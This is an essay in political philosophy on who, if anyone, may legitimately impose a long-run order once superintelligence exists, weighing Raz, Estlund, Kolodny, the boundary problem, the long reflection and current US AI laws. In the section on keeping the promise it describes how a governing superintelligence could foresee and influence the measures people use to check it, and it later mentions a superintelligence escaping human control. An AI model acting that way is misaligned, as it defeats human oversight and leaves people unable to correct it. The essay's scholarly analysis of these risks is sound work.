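Several actors may each be able to impose a settlement, which affects how far any of them should trust its own judgement. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each take an initiative that affects the others. If each acts on personal judgement alone, the initiative will go ahead more often than it should.

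Suppose that ten actors could each impose a settlement, that doing so would be a mistake, and that each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that it should act. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one imposes the settlement is about 65%. To reduce that risk to 10%, each actor's chance of error would have to be only about 1%.

The calculation assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. If they read the same reports and overlook the same things, the overall risk falls towards 10%. If only one laboratory is far enough ahead to act, the risk is that laboratory's own error rate. Even so, an actor who finds that nine others could have acted and chose not to has some evidence that its own judgement is mistaken.

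Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, which makes each agent less ready to act alone. A majority vote is one way to apply it. If each of ten actors has an independent 10% chance of misjudging an initiative, the chance that at least six are wrong together is about one in 7,000. Requiring unanimity would let a single mistaken actor block a good initiative, which would happen 65% of the time at the same error rate.

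*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that the original paper on the curse admits the historical record does not support its principle of conformity. Scientists and dissidents have often ignored the opinion of their day and been right. But others could later correct or reject most of what they did, which is not true of a permanent settlement. The curse also applies to building superintelligence, since one overconfident laboratory is enough to do it. An actor who wants to stop the others can therefore use the same argument, but only to defend a halt.

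### Knowing best

If the actor really does know best, its best defence is Joseph Raz's service conception of authority. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out three conditions for such authority. The basic test is that people act better on their own reasons by obeying. Getting the answer right must also be more important than deciding for oneself, and the authority must base its directives on an attempt to weigh its subjects' reasons.

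A reckless laboratory already has an overwhelming reason not to kill everyone, so an order to stop could meet all three conditions. An order about how people should spend their lives once machines do the work would often fail because, in Raz's view, people partly create what is valuable in their lives by choosing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of authority extends only to the people and commands for which obedience works better than using their own judgment, so an engineer who understands a system better than the ruler does has no duty to defer about it. Even people who ought to obey do not owe their obedience to the ruler, who gains no fundamental right to rule.

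Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz offers the wrong kind of reasons for authority. An investor might grow richer by treating every tip from her broker as an order, but that would not entitle the broker to give her orders or to hold her to account for ignoring one. Other critics complain that the theory leaves out any special bond between rulers and ruled. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, considers whether consent or membership of a community could create one. According to Kirby, Raz gives consent a very small role, except in marginal cases where it can legitimise a regime that would otherwise fall just short of legitimacy.

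In *Authority and Expertise*, Daniel Viehoff (2016) accepts much of Raz's idea but still concludes that experts may not rule. He starts with a case that favors someone who wants to impose a settlement. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor on board cannot treat him but can tell someone else what to do. That person has a duty to save the passenger if she can, and following the doctor's instructions is the best way to do it, so she ought to follow them because the doctor says so.

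The doctor's authority depends on two conditions that someone imposing a settlement may not meet. First, people must be able to recognise an expert more reliably than they can judge the matter themselves, or the expert's orders can't make up for their poor judgement. Someone who can't tell a doctor from a confident fraud gains nothing from a policy of obeying doctors. Second, to rule a whole society, an expert must be someone most of its members have reason to obey, but people in a divided society may have reason to follow different experts.

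People can often agree on who the technical experts are. Anyone can tell whether a shoe fits without being able to make one, and two patients with different ideas about medicine can see which doctor cures more people. Viehoff argues that moral expertise is different, because a person can check someone else's moral record only against her own considered view. People who disagree about morality will therefore pick different experts. How dangerous a training run is resembles a medical question more closely, although no one has a track record of preventing extinctions, while who should own AI systems and what they should be for are moral questions. Fabienne Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, adds that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody's expertise is robust enough.

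Someone imposing a settlement could reply that children benefit from obeying their parents without knowing why, and that perhaps humanity could benefit from obeying a wise machine in the same way. Viehoff allows that a policy of blind obedience might get everyone to follow the same authority, but he thinks such a policy is very unlikely to be worth adopting. Children can usually rely on their parents, but obeying any machine that claimed to be wise would be much riskier.

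Raz wrote that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". If so, an actor that imposed a settlement secretly or overnight would start without authority even if it were right, because outsiders would have had no chance to learn that it was right. Kirby points out that Raz seems to drop this requirement elsewhere, when he defends governments that promote true values among citizens who hold false ones. The imposer can use that version of the theory, but Kirby argues that it gives up the idea that attracted believers in freedom to Raz, that people who follow an authority are still using their own judgement about whom to follow.

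### Keeping the promise

An actor may be right about everything and still keep the power for itself. In a paper on authority when the ruler is vastly more capable than the ruled, Rost discusses a famous counterexample, Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC with a limit of six months. He dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But a Roman dictator was only somewhat more powerful than everyone else, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered for refusing. An actor with the only superintelligence could ignore these constraints.

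In the paper's main argument, Rost assumes favourable conditions for an AI with a role in government. The AI has a limited mandate, which human institutions must renew periodically and can override, and it at least tries to do its job. Rost then applies six tests, which cover legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct or shut down the system, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and whether society can cope if it fails. Four show failures that come directly from the gap in ability between the AI and humans. Rost thinks that better institutions could deal with the problems of scope and of coping with failure, but that incomprehensible reasons and permanent domination require new theory in political philosophy.

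The usual safeguards may not work on a superintelligence that governs. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else, so a weakness in one check doesn't disable the others. With a superintelligence, every check depends on people's ability to evaluate what it is doing, so all the checks weaken if people lose that ability. Judging it purely by its results has the same problem, because it can foresee and influence the measures people use.

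Much of this carries over to a company that controls a superintelligence, if outsiders have nothing comparable. Rost considers only a single system and allows that several systems with different aims might check one another. Whoever imposes a settlement could make their promise more believable by leaving other people with capable AI of their own, perhaps because it would then be harder to impose anything.

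### Rescue, rights and bosses

People accept some violations of rights in emergencies. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a stranger's locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Few people think he should have frozen to death out of respect for property, although he owes the owner compensation. If humanity faces a similar emergency, perhaps someone may impose a settlement without consent.

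Some defenders of natural rights reject the comparison with the hiker, because they hold that rights limit what anyone may do to people, even to prevent more violations elsewhere. I think most people would abandon this position before the stakes reached extinction. But the hiker who shelters in the cabin has no claim to keep it when the weather clears, so his example supports a temporary halt but not a lasting settlement.

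David Estlund's point that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule applies even in an emergency. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, observes that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's skill. If knowing the truth gave people a right to rule, the followers of the true religion, whichever it is, would be entitled to govern everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt it. A company that claims to have found the right values for a superintelligence is making the same kind of claim.

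Estlund requires a justification that is acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which exclude the crazy and the vicious but include many that are merely mistaken. Requiring everyone's acceptance would give fanatics a veto. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he stresses that "What makes you boss?" is a real question that can have good answers. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a far better answer than "because there are more of us".

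Caplan is right about bare numbers, but Estlund does not rely on them. He compares democracy with a jury. The verdict of a properly conducted trial binds the jailer even when it is wrong, because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth and this is evident from every qualified point of view. A company's private judgement might be more accurate than a jury's but would lack this public standing. The weak spot in Estlund's argument is the word "qualified", since, as Viehoff notes, critics doubt that there is any principled way to decide who counts as qualified.

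Estlund's idea of "normative consent" could give an imposer limited support. He thinks that a person who would be wrong to refuse an authority may have to obey it as if she had agreed. For example, if people set up a decent jury system where there had been no criminal courts, it would be wrong to reject its authority. An imposer might argue that it is also wrong to reject whoever is preventing extinction. But Estlund offers the idea as plausible for authority "rather than coercion or other invasive actions". Normative consent might therefore oblige a laboratory to obey a fair body's order to stop, but it would not license anyone to sabotage the laboratory. And refusing a particular company's authority is hardly wrong if a fairer body could do the same work.

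The philosopher Jason Brennan, quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, argues for giving knowledgeable people more political power on the grounds that incompetent people may not exercise power over others. He does not claim that expertise itself gives anyone a right to rule, and he agrees that a nutritionist may not force anyone onto a diet, however good it is. Applied to AI, this is a good argument for stopping a developer who gambles with everyone's life, but not for letting whoever stops the developer rule.

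Niko Kolodny gives another account of the wrong. In a pair of 2014 articles called "Rule over None", he traced the value of democracy to people's interest in not being anyone's inferior, which they secure by having an equal opportunity to influence the decisions that bind them. Under a company's settlement, eight billion people would depend on choices made by a few hundred, and they would be inferiors even if they were treated generously. Arneson would reply that being someone's inferior is better than being dead, and few people would disagree. But Kolodny's objection cannot be dismissed for giving every individual a veto, because he asks only for an equal say.

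### A halt by a company and a halt by two states

A company might disable its rivals' systems and, eighteen months later, hand its superintelligence to elected bodies. It has imposed an interim measure if those bodies can change the system's aims, switch it off and let the rivals resume. If they cannot alter the system, the company has imposed a settlement, even though the elected bodies now formally own it.

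The company could prove its good faith by giving the elected bodies control before it moved against anyone. But then it could also let them decide whether to order the halt. If it refuses, the reason should be that there is no time, not that they might say no. Viehoff's argument leaves the company's engineers a respectable role, since voters and institutions may consider expertise when they choose who fills an office, even though the office's authority doesn't come from expertise.

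Suppose that two powerful states impose a temporary halt on all other countries. Requiring both to agree reduces the risk of a mistake. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance of a mistaken halt is 1% when both must agree and 19% when either can act alone. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because both would gain from stopping everyone else. If they keep building AI themselves, the halt gives them a head start. It looks more like a rescue if they stop too, let other countries inspect them, and set a date when the halt ends unless those countries renew it.

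A state's right to govern its own citizens does not give it authority over foreigners. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one way a state can gain some of that authority from others. The United Nations Security Council can lift the general ban on war for particular states, though it usually does not order them to fight. Two states could ask for similar permission to enforce a halt. This would answer the charge that they had appointed themselves, although the people living under the halt would still have had no direct say in it.

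### Endorsement after the fact

Finally, suppose an actor imposes a permanent order, it is as benevolent as promised, and thirty years later everyone endorses it. Does this cure the wrong of having imposed it?

The law of agency allows approval after the fact. If a broker sells a woman's house without her authority, she can ratify the sale later, which binds her as if she had approved it beforehand. Her approval counts only if she knows the important facts and is free to reject the sale. To ratify the new order in the same way, people living under it would need to know how it began and what the alternatives had been, and they would need the power to end it. A permanent order denies them that power, so their approval is closer to praise than to ratification. Some of the people on whom the actor first imposed it will also have died, and the survivors cannot ratify it for them.

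People's approval of an imposed settlement may also be a product of the settlement itself. Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a justification for power should count for nothing if that power produced the acceptance. A superintelligence that teaches children, selects the news and talks to everyone daily could produce a great deal of acceptance without lying.

Praise is evidence that an order is good only if a bad order would have been less likely to receive it. Suppose an order is equally likely to be good or bad, and 95% of good orders would win universal praise but only 20% of bad ones would. Universal praise then raises the chance that the order is good from 50% to 83%. If bad orders are persuasive enough to win universal praise 95% of the time too, the chance stays at 50%.

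Every society shapes its members' opinions. Democracies teach children to approve of democracy, but adults' support for it still has value because in a tolerable democracy people hear rival views, can compare their country with others, and can vote out the government that designed the curriculum. An imposed order could earn more trust by preserving similar conditions, for example by leaving some media and schools outside its control and letting some communities live under different arrangements. If people still endorsed the order, and could end it, their endorsement would give it authority from then on, but would not mean that they had authorised the original imposition.

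The main theories would judge the three cases roughly as follows.

| What legitimacy depends on | A company halts its rivals, then hands over power | Two states temporarily halt the rest | A permanent benevolent order that everyone later endorses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | Success if the elected bodies govern well | Partial success, since it only buys time | Success |
| Service to people's own reasons (Raz) | Success if others could verify the danger and the elected bodies serve people well | Partial success while others can verify the danger | Partial success at best, since it decides matters that people should decide for themselves |
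| Actual consent | Partial success: self-defence may justify the halt, but later rule needs consent | Partial success on the same ground of self-defence | Partial success if people can withdraw their endorsement, otherwise failure |
| Acceptability to all qualified views (Estlund) | Partial success: the new order may be legitimate although the halt was not | Failure unless the terms are acceptable to the countries that must stop | Success if people would accept it without its influence, otherwise failure |
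| Equal standing (Kolodny) | Partial success, because the inequality ends | Failure if the two states exempt themselves, otherwise partial success | Failure |

*The Grounds of Political Legitimacy* (Peter 2020) distinguishes theories that ground legitimacy in people's wills, in their beliefs, or in facts that hold whatever anyone wills or believes. This distinction helps explain why endorsement changes some of these verdicts but not others. Endorsement expresses will and belief, so it can matter a great deal to a theory of consent or acceptability. For someone who cares only about results, the order was already a success before anyone endorsed it. For Kolodny, it remains a failure as long as a few people rule and the rest have no say, even if the rest are happy with it.

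## Who is entitled to choose the long-run order

If the company with the superintelligence offers to hold a vote instead of imposing a settlement, somebody must first decide who can vote. Putting that question to a vote would require deciding who can vote on it, and so on without end.

Political theorists call this the boundary problem, after a 1983 paper by Frederick Whelan, who concluded that a group cannot use democracy to settle who belongs to it. Robert Dahl, who had complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy almost totally neglected the question, agreed that democratic ideas give no definite answer to it. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius gives the example of the Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic each held a referendum on it, while the British government spoke for the people of Great Britain.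 An old-style Unionist would have wanted a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called either of those gerrymandering, though both could have been sincere democrats.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that each people should define itself. Dahl replied that on this view Britain was already a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. In *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (2012), Song argues that Whelan's circle is vicious only if democracy is just a procedure. If people value democracy for treating them as equals, they can ask which electorate would best treat them as equals. In *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012), Arash Abizadeh traces the difficulty to the assumption that a bounded people exists before politics and authorises it.

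### Everyone affected or everyone bound

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) describes the intuition that people want a say in what significantly affects their lives because without one they are at the mercy of forces they hardly control.

Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that the all-affected principle covers more people than it first appears. Who is affected by a decision depends on what the voters decide, which in turn depends on who can vote and which options they consider. To avoid this circularity, the electorate has to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which on most large questions is nearly everybody. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading and concludes that the principle cannot be used to draw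 boundaries between democratic bodies, which was its original purpose. This problem matters less for superintelligence, because a decision that might kill everyone affects everyone on any reading of the principle.

Many supporters of the principle also want each person's influence to be proportional to what they have at stake. A woman of 25 might have sixty years to lose and a man of 90 might have four, so if stakes are measured in years, she gets fifteen votes to his one. But the old and the sick stand to gain most from an early launch, so he could claim the bigger vote. Someone has to decide what counts as a stake before the voting starts, and that decision could determine the result.

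In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller (2020) doubts that having a stake in a decision entitles anyone to vote on it. Job candidates have a large stake in the selection committee's choice, but nobody thinks they should sit on the committee. Employees of firms competing for a government contract have no right to help award it. Such people can demand that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration and, occasionally, consult them.

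Miller prefers the all-subjected principle, at least for deciding who should vote. It gives a say to everyone whom a body's decisions bind, or whom that body can force to obey. Such power threatens people's control over their own lives, and a vote gives them some protection. Abizadeh argued in 2008 that even this principle has no natural limit, because a state that guards its borders coerces the foreigners it keeps out, so they too may claim a say in how it does so. Arrhenius adds that South African law already binds everyone on Earth, in the sense that anyone who went there and broke it would be liable to prosecution. Miller replies that subjection counts only if it actually shapes a person's life by opening some options and closing others, which South African law does not do for someone who would break it only on a trip they will never take.

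### A decision in one country that reaches everyone

Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant stood across the water from Copenhagen, with the whole city within 40 kilometres. The Swedish parliament chose the site. Arrhenius points out that Danes had hardly any influence over the choice, although they would arguably have suffered most from a serious accident.

Suppose the United States permits a company to release a superintelligence. The all-affected principle gives a herder in Mongolia a say in this, since the release might kill him. The all-subjected principle may give him none, because a launch does not order him to do anything. If the United States then forbids every other country to build a rival and enforces the ban, it is giving orders to foreigners. Miller could answer that the herder was never going to build a superintelligence, so the ban hardly constrains him. That answer would not work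 for a settlement that determined what the system does for people and who receives its income, because such a settlement would shape the herder's life as much as his own country's laws do. Both principles therefore support giving him a say in the settlement.

Miller thinks that theorists have concentrated too much on the electorate. One can also fix a mismatch between those who decide and those who live with the result by shrinking the area a decision covers or taking the issue off the agenda. If a state makes laws for foreigners that it doesn't need for self-defence, he would rather it stop than give them votes. This idea is attractive for the settlement. Mongolians might care less about voting in American elections than about the American government having no power over how they live. It does not help with the launch, because no one can confine the risk of extinction to one area.

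Miller also gives democratic reasons for leaving most decisions to national publics. In a stable group that makes many decisions, each member can expect to win fairly often if no permanent majority forms. Solidarity leads the losers to comply and the winners to moderate their demands. Existing states often have both stability and solidarity. Song agrees, and adds that states secure the rights that political equality requires and give representatives identifiable constituents.

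These are good reasons for leaving ordinary AI laws to national parliaments, but they don't apply to the choice of a permanent order. Miller concedes that in a single decision the majority normally gets its way and the minority loses, and that influence evens out only over a series of decisions. A settlement that nobody can reopen is a single decision. He also allows for merging two units when neither can decide anything without seriously affecting the other. Superintelligence would connect everyone's interests in this way, though it would not create solidarity between Mongolians and Americans.

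If foreigners have no vote, they depend on the deciding state to give their interests due consideration. The Danes could lobby the Swedish government, which had to deal with Denmark on many other matters. A state with the world's only superintelligence might need nothing from other countries, which would then lack that leverage.

### Builders and investors

If the fast burst of progress that Forethought could not rule out happens, the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) would decide what happens next, including whether to hand power back. But having that power would not entitle the builders to choose the long-run order. Builders who claim that right usually point to their labour and their competence. People normally own what they make, and these engineers spent years on a machine that they understand better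 than anyone.

The developers' work may give them a claim to the machine, but, like the firm in Simmons's comparison, they gain no right to rule anyone through that work. They also didn't do all of it. *The Right to AI* (2025) bases the public's claim to take part in AI decisions partly on the fact that the public produced the data. If work creates a claim, everyone whose writing helped train the system has a small one.

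Competence entitles the builders to be heard, for the reasons Viehoff and Estlund supply above, but not to rule. Others should be heard too. Rost cites Hélène Landemore's argument that a diverse group deliberating together outperforms individual experts, however capable they are. This seems doubtful for deciding whether a training run is safe, and more plausible for deciding what people should do with the next thousand years. Builders also cannot easily claim that asking the public is impractical. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Anthropic's own researchers showed that democratic input works and would change the results.

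The case for investors is more developed. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to individuals, funds and governments worldwide, including rival states. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively. To make that promise credible, several foreign countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and the company's data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. Bostrom argues that property law is older and more robust than any new institution designed for AI, that rival states with a stake in the project would have less reason to race or sabotage it, and that the plan could start immediately.

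He also claims that the plan is fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans shared control equally and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide.

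The ranking reverses if we compare how much control the top 1% of humanity would hold. If the American project spread control equally over 4.2% of humanity, no 1% could hold more than 1 ÷ 4.2 of it, or about 24%. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and Bostrom himself thinks that shares are more concentrated than wealth. So open investment includes more people, but it gives the top 1% more control than the American project does.

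Votes can also be far more concentrated than shares. One of Bostrom's illustrations has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and he suggests that founders might receive the 1,000-vote shares. If founders held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and the public held the other 99%, each with one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes. A company could therefore sell shares to half the world while its founders kept control. Bostrom says that the numbers are only illustrative and that both votes and profits should ideally be widely spread.

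Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, and asks what they would have under any realistic alternative. Governments, charities and religious bodies could buy shares on their behalf. This is a reasonable defence of the plan as an improvement, but it does not show that influence ought to follow wealth.

In the online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a commenter who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation objected that the plan legitimises an enormous windfall for founders and early investors, and that their work had made human extinction more likely. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating the gains of people who invested under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily, for example by adding ten percentage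 points to the tax rate on gains above a trillion dollars.

His reply is convincing about money. Investors bought a claim on profits and some votes in a company, under rules that never offered them the right to choose humanity's future. Bostrom doesn't really say otherwise, since he intends the plan mainly for the period before full superintelligence. But he does hope it will shape the initial conditions for whatever follows, and it is odd for a temporary plan to include promises that no later government can easily break.

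### States, democracies and everyone

The host state can already order the company to stop, and its citizens can vote out a government that fails to do so. No other claimant has both advantages today. But the company also endangers people outside the state's jurisdiction, and even the citizens' control may be weak. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died.

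If a group of democracies made the choice, more people would be represented and the governments involved would still answer to voters. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours such a coalition, with the United States as a member. A companion piece, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, compares it with a project led by the United Nations. The coalition would be more feasible, would concede less to authoritarian governments and would avoid deadlock in the Security Council. It would also be less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict, and it would be less legitimate, because ten governments' mandates from their own voters do not give them authority over an eleventh country. People living under a dictatorship would have no say, even though they did not choose the dictatorship.

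All states together could speak for almost everyone, at least formally. Miller thinks rules negotiated between states can be legitimate even when no public directly controls them. But an autocrat's agreement is little evidence of what his subjects want. Bostrom also doubts that giving AGI to a world body is practical, because today's power-holders have little incentive to do so, treaties are slow, and a project with staff from nearly 200 countries would struggle to keep secrets.

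The remaining candidate is all persons, whose claim follows most directly from both the all-affected and the all-subjected principles. Song objects that an electorate of everyone would be too large and too unstable for political equality and solidarity. This problem would be less serious if that electorate decided fewer matters. Arrhenius observes that the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is not Icelanders' business, but that the teachers' hair spray is if it destroys the ozone layer. He also denies that being disgusted by another person's choice of books gives anyone power over that choice. A worldwide public could likewise decide who controls superintelligence and which uses of it are forbidden to everyone, while leaving Icelanders to decide how their own schools use it.

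*Who Should Decide* separates the question of who should make a decision from the questions of how they should make it and what the right answer is. Engineers have knowledge that should inform the choice, investors have a claim to some of the proceeds, and the host state has the means to enforce a choice, but none of this entitles them to make it. The people of the world have the best claim to the choice but no institution through which to make it, so for now anyone who acts will act partly on behalf of people who have not appointed them.

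### Those who cannot vote yet

An electorate of all adults would still leave out more than two billion children, who will probably live under the settlement the longest. States exclude children because they lack the knowledge to defend their interests, and use age as a rough test of that knowledge. Arrhenius asks whether one age limit suits every kind of decision. A seven-year-old could not compare two charters for superintelligence, but many adults couldn't either, and the case for excluding children is weaker when the result will still bind them at fifty. Arrhenius mentions representation by proxy for those who can't take part. A parent is an obvious proxy for a child, but their interests can differ. For instance, a parent who needs a cure now may want to accept more risk to get it than is good for the child.

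Future generations do not yet have parents who could speak for them. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in September 1789 that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not dispose of it for ever. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in under nineteen years, and proposed that every constitution and law should lapse after that. Thomas Paine likewise attacked "the vanity and presumption of governing beyond the grave" in *Rights of Man* (1791).

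Madison answered that some debts pay for things that later generations enjoy, such as independence, and that a constitution would cause a dangerous struggle each time it expired. He also thought that people who leave a law in force when they could repeal it have tacitly agreed to it. This is a good defence of old constitutions, but not of a settlement that nobody can repeal.

Torbjörn Tännsjö notes in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* that influence in proportion to stakes fits best with the idea of democracy as a way of adding up interests. But if future people had proxies, those proxies would win every vote, because people not yet born will vastly outnumber the living if humanity lasts. The proxies would also be living people guessing at what the unborn will want. And since the choice affects who will ever be born, who gets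 a vote would again depend on the outcome. A veto over irreversible decisions would suit the unborn better than a block of votes, because a proxy could use it without knowing what they will prefer.

Arrhenius counts animals among the beings that proxies could represent. Bostrom imagines a future in which humans and animals live alongside digital minds with many different kinds of moral status. If some of those minds deserve a say, giving each mind one vote becomes dangerous, because anyone able to copy a mind a million times could create a million voters. Someone would first have to decide which minds get a vote and how many votes each gets, and present-day humans would be making that decision with a stake in the outcome.

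### Keeping the choice open

The objections from Paine and Jefferson suggest that people alive today have the authority to keep the final choice open, but not to make it. The philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill have promoted a similar plan, mainly because they think nobody yet knows what an ideal future would be. In Ord's version, humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and comparable disasters. People then work out what they really want, in a "long reflection", before they do anything irreversible. Humanity sets out to achieve its potential only after that. EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long the reflection might last, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

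MacAskill has since generalized the idea. Writing for Forethought, he compares humanity to lost adventurers who don't know their destination but know they should climb to higher ground. He calls the equivalent position for humanity "viatopia" and regards the long reflection as only one form it might take. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he takes the US Constitutional Convention as a model because it fixed a process that allowed experiments and left the outcome open.

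The economist Robin Hanson attacked the plan in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He argues that small local choices add up within decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require controlling ordinary life far more closely than preventing nuclear war does, and would amount to world government. He also expects that people would grow used to a static society and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

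Ord hoped to avoid a single world state, and guessed that safety would need only the minimum of binding international rules to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. But Hanson's point is about the reflection itself, and one of Ord's examples of a step to postpone is giving people the freedom to adopt new biological forms. Forbidding that keeps the option open for humanity, but people who want to adopt a new form now can't.

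Making the world safe may also settle in advance the questions that people were supposed to reflect on. According to an objection reported on the EA Forum, removing nearly all risk of extinction would itself require large, irreversible decisions about world government, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* argues that because people expect advanced AI within a century or two, a reflection lasting many centuries may come too late to affect how they handle it.

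Others in that discussion defend the plan by comparison. One calls it rather dystopian but still better than a world that AI has destroyed, and adds that most of human history was nearly static anyway. Hanson would prefer unrestrained competition among digital copies of human minds to endless reflection, and he doubts that rules adopted after a century of reflection would improve matters. Keeping options open is therefore not neutral between rival visions of the future, because it favours people who are able to wait over those who are not and requires a guardian with the power to stop everybody else.

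A narrower guardian would be easier to justify. It could prevent extinction and any permanent seizure of power, and leave people free to change their own lives and countries, even irreversibly. This gives up some of what Ord wanted, because a free world will drift in directions that nobody chose. It also fits Jefferson's principle, with its nineteen-year terms, better than a plan that binds people for ten thousand years.

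There would still have to be a rule for ending the guardian's power. If a simple majority could end the reflection, and each nineteen-year term brought a 1% chance of such a vote, the reflection would have about a 0.5% chance of lasting ten thousand years. Requiring near-unanimity would make it far more durable. Whoever wrote the rule would largely determine how long people lived under it, and almost none of those people would have been alive to vote on it.

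## Whether frontier AI development has a democratic mandate

Nobody has begun a long reflection, and several companies are already building towards superintelligence. Most of the leading ones are American, so they may have the public's authority to do this, through an election, a statute or something less formal.

A democratic mandate is authority for a decision that comes from a public process able to approve, refuse or revoke it. Austria held such a process in November 1978, when the government asked voters whether a newly built nuclear power station at Zwentendorf should start up. About 50.5% said no, and the reactor never ran. The referendum did reasonably well on four tests:

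1. Someone put the question. Austrians voted on the power station itself, not on a party that happened to have a view about it.
2. The people who answered were entitled to. Austrians would have lived with the plant and paid for it, although people across the border in Czechoslovakia had no vote.
3. They had adequate information. The government had staged public debates between experts on both sides.
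4. The answer could bind and be revoked. The government had to obey it, and a later parliament could change the law.

A parliament can pass these tests as well as a referendum can, and a process may pass some of them only in part.

### Elections

American voters came closest to voting on AI in 2024, when they elected Donald Trump on a platform that promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI. His supporters could say that voters chose light regulation and got it. According to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), Trump later threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against the frontier companies if they tried to slow down.

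But the promise to repeal an executive order was one among dozens, and it was not a promise to build machines that outperform people at nearly everything. Someone who voted for Trump because of inflation did not thereby approve superintelligence. Voters who do care about AI may also have nobody to vote for. In the September 2026 poll that Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) draws on, 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

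Elections do better on the fourth test, since voters can remove a government that ignores them, but this helps only if they can do it in time. A Congress elected in 2028 can repeal its predecessor's tax, but it can't recall a superintelligence that has already escaped human control. A mandate for an irreversible step therefore has to come before the step is taken.

American elections also leave out about 96% of the people whom a launch would affect. China's leading developers work under a government that voters cannot remove, so elections there can hardly give them a mandate.

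### What legislatures have decided

Three American states have passed laws specifically about frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

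All three laws regulate how companies build AI, but none requires them to get permission before building a more capable system. California's legislature came closer in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The state laws still give frontier developers some claim to a mandate, probably the best that any of them has. Legislators who regulate an activity know about it and have decided to let it continue. California's law defines catastrophic risk, which shows that the legislators considered the possibility of disaster. They were elected, their law is binding, and they can repeal it.

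Disclosure laws give frontier AI development only a limited democratic mandate. Californians cannot consent on behalf of people in other states, let alone other countries. A legislature that requires companies to disclose their safety plans and accidents also presumably thinks it lacks this information, in which case it has not yet made an informed decision about whether the work should continue. The laws may be most valuable for providing the information that a later decision would need.

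One federal bill addresses whether advanced AI development should continue. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it, but bills fail for many reasons, including a crowded calendar, so this inaction is not a decision to let development continue. If Congress debated the bill properly and voted it down, AI companies would have a much stronger mandate than they have now, at least from Americans, so their supporters also have a reason to want a vote.

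In late September 2026 the president brought the heads of the frontier companies to Washington to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. Austin objects that neither a legislature nor the public chose any of this. A defender could answer that the public chose the president. But the accord still fails the fourth test, because the companies only promised one another good behaviour and no court will enforce those promises.

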